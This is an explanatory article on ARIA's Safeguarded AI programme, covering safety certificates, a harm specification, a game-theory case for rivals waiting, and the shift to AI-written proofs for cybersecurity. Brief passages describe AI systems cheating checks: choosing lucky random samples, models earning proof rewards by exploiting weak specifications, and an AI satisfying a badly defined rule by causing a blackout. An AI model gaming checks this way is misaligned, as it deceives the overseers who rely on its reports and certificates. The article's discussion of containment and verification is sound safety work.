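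The certificate has to cover every starting condition that the people auditing the model consider plausible. If I is the set of those conditions and *p* is the acceptable risk, the requirement is

`P(something unsafe happens, starting from C) ≤ p for every C in I`

This is the worst-case test from his 2022 plan, applied to starting conditions. A grid controller that works perfectly in 999 kinds of weather but always causes a blackout in one other would fail the test, even though its average failure rate is only 0.1%.

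For a system that involves chance, the certificate can be surprisingly short. One type on davidad's list uses a supermartingale, which is a score whose expected value never rises. Imagine a machine with a fault counter that goes up or down by 1 every minute with equal probability. The machine shuts down safely at 0 and fails at 20,000. The certificate is the formula

`score = counter ÷ 20,000`

The score is never negative, it equals 1 when the machine fails, and its expected value a minute from now always equals its present value. If the counter starts at 1, the score starts at 1/20,000. The chance of ever failing can't be higher than that, since a higher chance of reaching a score of 1 would mean the expected score had risen. The checker only has to confirm those facts about the formula, without simulating the machine.

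Nobody could write such a formula by hand for a neural network that runs a power grid. An AI could train a second network to serve as the score, and the checker would test whether that network has the right properties. Ammann, who later took over the programme, thought this was a promising way to verify systems too complicated for ordinary proofs.

Davidad wasn't sure that AI would find enough certificates of this strict kind. In a revised thesis later in 2024, he also allowed estimates from random sampling, which are guaranteed to become correct only with enough computing. An AI could cheat by choosing lucky samples, so the checker would confirm that the random numbers came from a public source. Like the 2024 framework, the revised plan included a simpler backup policy.

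### A limit of 1 in 10,000

As an example of a safety specification, davidad proposed a limit on the harm an AI causes compared with doing nothing. In slightly simplified notation, it is

`P(some person v is harmed if the AI acts, and v is not harmed if it does nothing) < 1/10,000`

To apply this, the world model has to describe each possible future twice, once with the AI acting and once with it doing nothing, with the same weather and equipment failures in both. Suppose that somebody comes to harm in 3 of 100,000 equally likely futures when the AI acts, and that in 1 of those 3 the same person would have come to harm anyway. The AI is then responsible for harm in 2 futures out of 100,000, so it passes because the limit is 10 in 100,000.

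The formula gives less obvious results in other cases.

| What the AI does in 100,000 futures | Futures that count against it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harms one person in 3, of whom one would have come to harm anyway | 2 | passes |
| Harms one person in 11 and saves somebody else in 500 | 11 | fails |
| Kills a million people in 5 | 5 | passes |

An AI gets no credit for the people it saves, because the formula compares each person's fate with what would have happened to that same person. Many doctors and engineers work under a similarly cautious rule. The last row is more worrying, because the formula counts futures in which at least one person comes to harm, so a future with a million deaths counts the same as one with a single broken arm. A real specification would need a separate and much lower limit for disasters.

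"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. If the AI already runs the grid and doing nothing means stopping, the result would be a blackout that harms almost everyone, so the AI could cause a blackout itself without breaking the rule. For a grid, it would be better to compare the AI with the existing control system. The 2024 framework's definition of harm has the same weakness.

The period also matters, because a risk of 1 in 10,000 per day adds up to about 3.6% over a year. Davidad offered the formula only as an illustration, and people would settle these details for each application. But Ammann's 2026 thesis still gives a comparison with doing nothing as an example of what a specification might include.

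### Three reasons it might not work

Davidad expected most experts to consider his standard impossible or impractical. He divided the programme into three technical areas, each meant to address one common doubt.

| Technical area | The doubt | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify what it means to be safe in the real world | A tool that lets experts who aren't mathematicians build models and specifications |
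| Machine learning | Training an AI that provably meets a specification would cost too much to be competitive | A trained controller that, in simulation, has proven safety limits and also outperforms uncertified ones |
| Applications | Even if such AI existed, the economy would adopt ordinary AI instead | An organisation that uses a certified system in its real operations |

The scaffolding area began with theory. Engineers describe electrical networks with differential equations, while epidemiologists often use models based on chance. A safety proof may need both kinds of model, because a lockdown changes the demand for electricity. Davidad therefore wanted a common language for combining such models. ARIA funded 22 theory projects and asked the researchers to write a single, dissertation-length definition of it. One project went to Vanessa Kosoy, whose infra-Bayesianism had been part of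 the 2022 proposal. ARIA's *Funded projects* now lists at least seven of these projects as closed, including hers. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025) advertised £14.2 million for three to six teams to build the software that would put the theory to use.

ARIA planned to concentrate its machine learning funding much more, giving £18 million to one non-profit organisation. The organisation would train AI to draft world models, reason consistently about them, find safety guarantees and produce controllers that could pass the check. The scaffolding teams would publish their work openly, but davidad wanted this organisation to protect its models and even most of its ideas from leaks, because a method for making AI reliably satisfy any specification would also help someone with a harmful one. He wanted a board, with a duty to humanity, to decide what the organisation could release.

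For the applications, davidad wanted problems that scientists already understood and that were hard mainly because they had many interacting parts. A suitable problem also had to be predictable in principle, come in small and large versions, and have an existing solution to compare with. His examples included supply chains and clinical trials. These criteria were sensible for a four-year programme, but they ruled out most of the cases that had troubled critics of the 2024 framework, such as an unknown virus or a chatbot's effect on its readers. Success would have shown that some valuable systems could have safety certificates, but it would have left open how widely the method could be used.

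### Why rivals might agree to wait

Davidad hoped that a good demonstration would also lead rival companies and governments to agree to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, until those systems could protect people from rogue AIs. He thought such an agreement was possible if the wait lasted less than 15 years and the restricted AI still delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

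It sounds unlikely that anyone would give up 95% of a fortune for 15 years. The figures come from a simple game, set out in an appendix to the revised thesis, in which two players each choose between racing and the safe route. A player on the safe route gets only a share *s* of the possible income for *T* years, and all of it afterwards. Income in the distant future is worth less today, so davidad discounted it by the US interest rate at the time, 5.33% a year. The value of the safe route, as a share of the full prize, is then

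`g + s × (1 − g), where g = (1/1.0533)^T`

Davidad marked three points on a chart of the game. The last column applies the formula to each.

| | Years of waiting | Share of income meanwhile | Value kept overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people believed in 2024 | 30 | 3% | 23% |
| What they might believe after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 54% |
| What would then really be true | 10 | 17% | 66% |

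The safe route has to keep about half of the value, because davidad assumed a 50% chance that unrestricted AI would end in catastrophe. A player who races against a cautious rival will almost certainly win, but has only an even chance of avoiding catastrophe, so racing is worth about half the prize. If the safe route is worth more than that, a player who expects the other to be cautious should be cautious too. A 15-year wait at 5% comes to 49%, very close to the borderline.

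Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Each player does best by cooperating if the other cooperates, but if either expects the other to race, both will race. An agreement would therefore depend on trust, and davidad hoped rivals could build it by checking the certificates of each other's AI systems.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed 50% risk of catastrophe. Someone who puts the risk at 10% will value a certain win at 90% of the prize, and the safe route is worth far less than that even in the most favourable row of the table. Davidad's own calculations show that at lower levels of risk the game can become a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players race although both would be better off waiting. So a successful demonstration with a grid controller might not have been enough. Companies and governments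 would also have had to agree that unrestricted AI was extremely dangerous, which the demonstration could not have shown.

### The redirection

ARIA abandoned the machine-learning area in November 2025. It had already funded a first phase that gave up to five teams three and a half months to write full proposals for the £18 million. Shortly before the proposals were due, davidad told colleagues that he would probably choose none of them. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he recalls that the agency's chief technology officer then asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Davidad hadn't realised this was possible, and quickly agreed.

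He said every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, showed the same trend. He now expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the skills the programme needed "by default". There was therefore much less reason to pay a separate team to develop them, and the £18 million went to the tools instead.

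In early 2026 ARIA cancelled the planned second phase, in which teams would have built AI for physical systems such as grids and supply chains. Existing first-phase projects could finish, and a few might get extensions. New money would go mainly to cybersecurity. Davidad moved to an advisory role, and Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, became its director. She published a new thesis in May 2026.

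ARIA gave a different reason for this second change. Davidad had wanted to show that developers could offer AI in a much safer form than a general-purpose chatbot. That would reduce the danger only if people, including criminals, couldn't easily get the same capabilities from a model without safeguards such as a gatekeeper. ARIA had hypothesised that high-risk AI, useful for both good and harm, might not become openly available, but it concluded that events had disproved this.

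Ammann added that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so she turned to what she calls societal resilience, which means making software, infrastructure and institutions harder to damage. In the 2024 thesis, greater resilience was a hoped-for result of using AI behind gatekeepers. In 2026 it became the main objective and no longer depended on anyone agreeing to use a gatekeeper.

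ARIA described its conviction in the programme's vision as "unchanged", and its methods are the same. AI still drafts the formal models and searches for proofs, a small checker decides whether the proofs are valid, and people audit the specifications and assumptions. But ARIA no longer treats proof as a condition for deploying powerful AI. The 2024 plan would have kept an autonomous system switched off until it had a certificate. Under the new plan, ARIA will use whatever AI companies release to prove that other software is secure.

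### Whether AI supplied the missing skills

The forecast behind the first change has held up well for software. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) mentions one early sign. A team working on the proof language Lean used a general-purpose AI, with no special training in proofs, to rewrite the widely used compression library zlib. They proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. By October, Anthropic had reported security proofs by Claude for 123 libraries.

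In November 2026, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google published *AlphaProof Code*, which describes a project that matches ARIA's division of labour even more closely. They verified security properties of the software behind Signal, an encrypted messaging service. One AI agent wrote the specifications under human guidance. A team of other agents then searched for proofs without supervision, and Lean's checker accepted a proof only if it matched the approved specification. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The part people have to trust, the specifications and a description of the processor, is about 26,000 lines, which is a lot to review but 250 times shorter than the proof.

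So ARIA was probably right not to spend £18 million on training AI to write proofs. But the cancelled organisation would also have trained AI to build world models from scientific papers and measurements, and to produce controllers for physical systems that were both effective and easy to verify. Proofs about message encryption are little evidence that AI can do either. General-purpose models may acquire these skills too, but ARIA also cancelled the later applications, which were its most direct way to find out.

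The change also reversed davidad's approach to secrecy. In 2024 he wanted to develop the machine-learning skills in secret. By November 2025 he wanted AI companies to use the programme's open-source tools to train their next models. A model would get a reward for code with a valid proof, and he argued that this is much harder to cheat than a set of tests because a proof has to cover every case. But Tan's models earned such rewards by exploiting weak specifications, so AI companies would need a large supply of good specifications as well as a good checker.

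### What the first application teams produced

ARIA chose nine teams for the first phase of the applications work, two of them led by Oxford researchers, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). The teams' task was mostly to prepare by finding out what users needed, collecting data, and writing models and specifications by hand while others built the tools.

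One team, SAILS, studied medicine supply chains. ARIA reports that the team's leaders, from the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains. They built a library of mathematical models of supply processes, identified the most promising uses for safeguarded AI, and began working with companies to build and test systems. ARIA does not mention any certified system in operation or any measured saving.

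This is reasonable progress for a preparatory project, but it doesn't show whether organisations would choose certified AI over ordinary AI, which was the doubt the applications area was set up to address. Davidad had planned to answer that question in the second phase. Ammann still wants to reach energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, and is considering another call for applications in 2027, the programme's last year. A call that late would leave very little time to put a certified controller into a working grid.

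### Tools for AI agents

The programme's ambitions are now mostly for its tools. Today's proof software is designed for people, who store proofs in text files and work on a few at a time. Ammann wants a system in which thousands of AI agents could work on one enormous proof in parallel, each with its own copy of a proof database. An agent could add a theorem only with a valid proof, so other agents could rely on the theorems they found there. The database would also keep failed attempts so that people could trace how the agents reached a result.

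She compares the most ambitious version to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model of data, which became the basis of most business databases, though success on that scale is still only a hope.

People would need different tools to audit the results. Ammann wants software that finds hidden assumptions and strange cases in a specification, shows them to reviewers, and directs reviewers' attention to the decisions that matter most, so that a small team can supervise a much larger group of AI agents. Faster proof search won't help much if the team can't supervise the agents effectively.

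Ammann also worries, as Dickson had, about whether outsiders can tell that a proof applies to the actual product. Companies may want to prove that their software is safe without showing anyone the code. Cryptographers have methods for this, called zero-knowledge proofs, but she thinks they need much more work before people can use them for this purpose.

Her plan assumes that people can use AI for this work without trusting it blindly. She still lists the AI's alignment among her open questions, because how much it can help depends on how reliable it is.

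### Eight cybersecurity projects

Cybersecurity suits formal proof better than most subjects. ARIA's call for proposals, published in May 2026, defines "pure cyber" attacks as those that work only by sending data to a machine. An attacker succeeds by finding an input that makes the software do something its designers did not intend. If engineers can describe every acceptable behaviour and prove that the software never does anything else, no such input exists. The world model here mainly describes a computer, and people understand computers far better than epidemics or human behaviour.

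HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA from 2012 to 2017, is a precedent. Its researchers built formally verified control software for vehicles, including a helicopter that can carry a crew, and expert attackers could not break into the software. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, became ARIA's chief executive around the time of the redirection. Davidad's favourite idea was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which used to communicate over dedicated wires and now often use the internet.

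Ammann's main argument for proof is that finding and repairing bugs one at a time favours the attacker. AI helps both sides find bugs, but a defender also has to test each repair and install it on old machines that can't easily be taken out of service. A proof can remove a whole class of bugs at once.

These proofs can't stop every kind of attack. The definition of pure cyber excludes attacks that rely on tricking employees, badly configured systems, sabotaged suppliers, or measuring a machine's physical side effects, such as its power use. ARIA estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30 to 40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, or at least a trillion pounds a year, so most of the cost comes from attacks the proofs would not stop.

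Like the first seL4 proof, a proof about source code assumes that the compiler and the processor work correctly. ARIA wants teams to extend their proofs first to the compiled program and eventually to the chip. For many processors, the only official description is hundreds of pages of prose, which two manufacturers may interpret differently. Somebody has to turn that prose into a formal model before the proofs can begin.

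The call offered £20 million, and by November 2026 ARIA was backing eight projects with £22 million. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The containment work resembles the original gatekeeper in that it puts a proven barrier around an AI. But the barrier would limit what the AI can do to a computer system, whereas davidad's gatekeeper had to assess what the AI would do to the world.

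ARIA plans to test the verified components by attacking them, because a specification may be incomplete or rest on assumptions that fail in practice. Under the call, the building teams work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent team spends a week trying to break it, and everyone spends the last week studying the results and choosing a harder target. The attackers can watch the whole development process and use AI as freely as the builders.

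A successful attack would show exactly which assumption was wrong. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because the attackers have one week to test all the teams' systems, while a real adversary has no time limit. The teams have until the end of November 2027, which is enough time for the earliest teams to go through about eight cycles.
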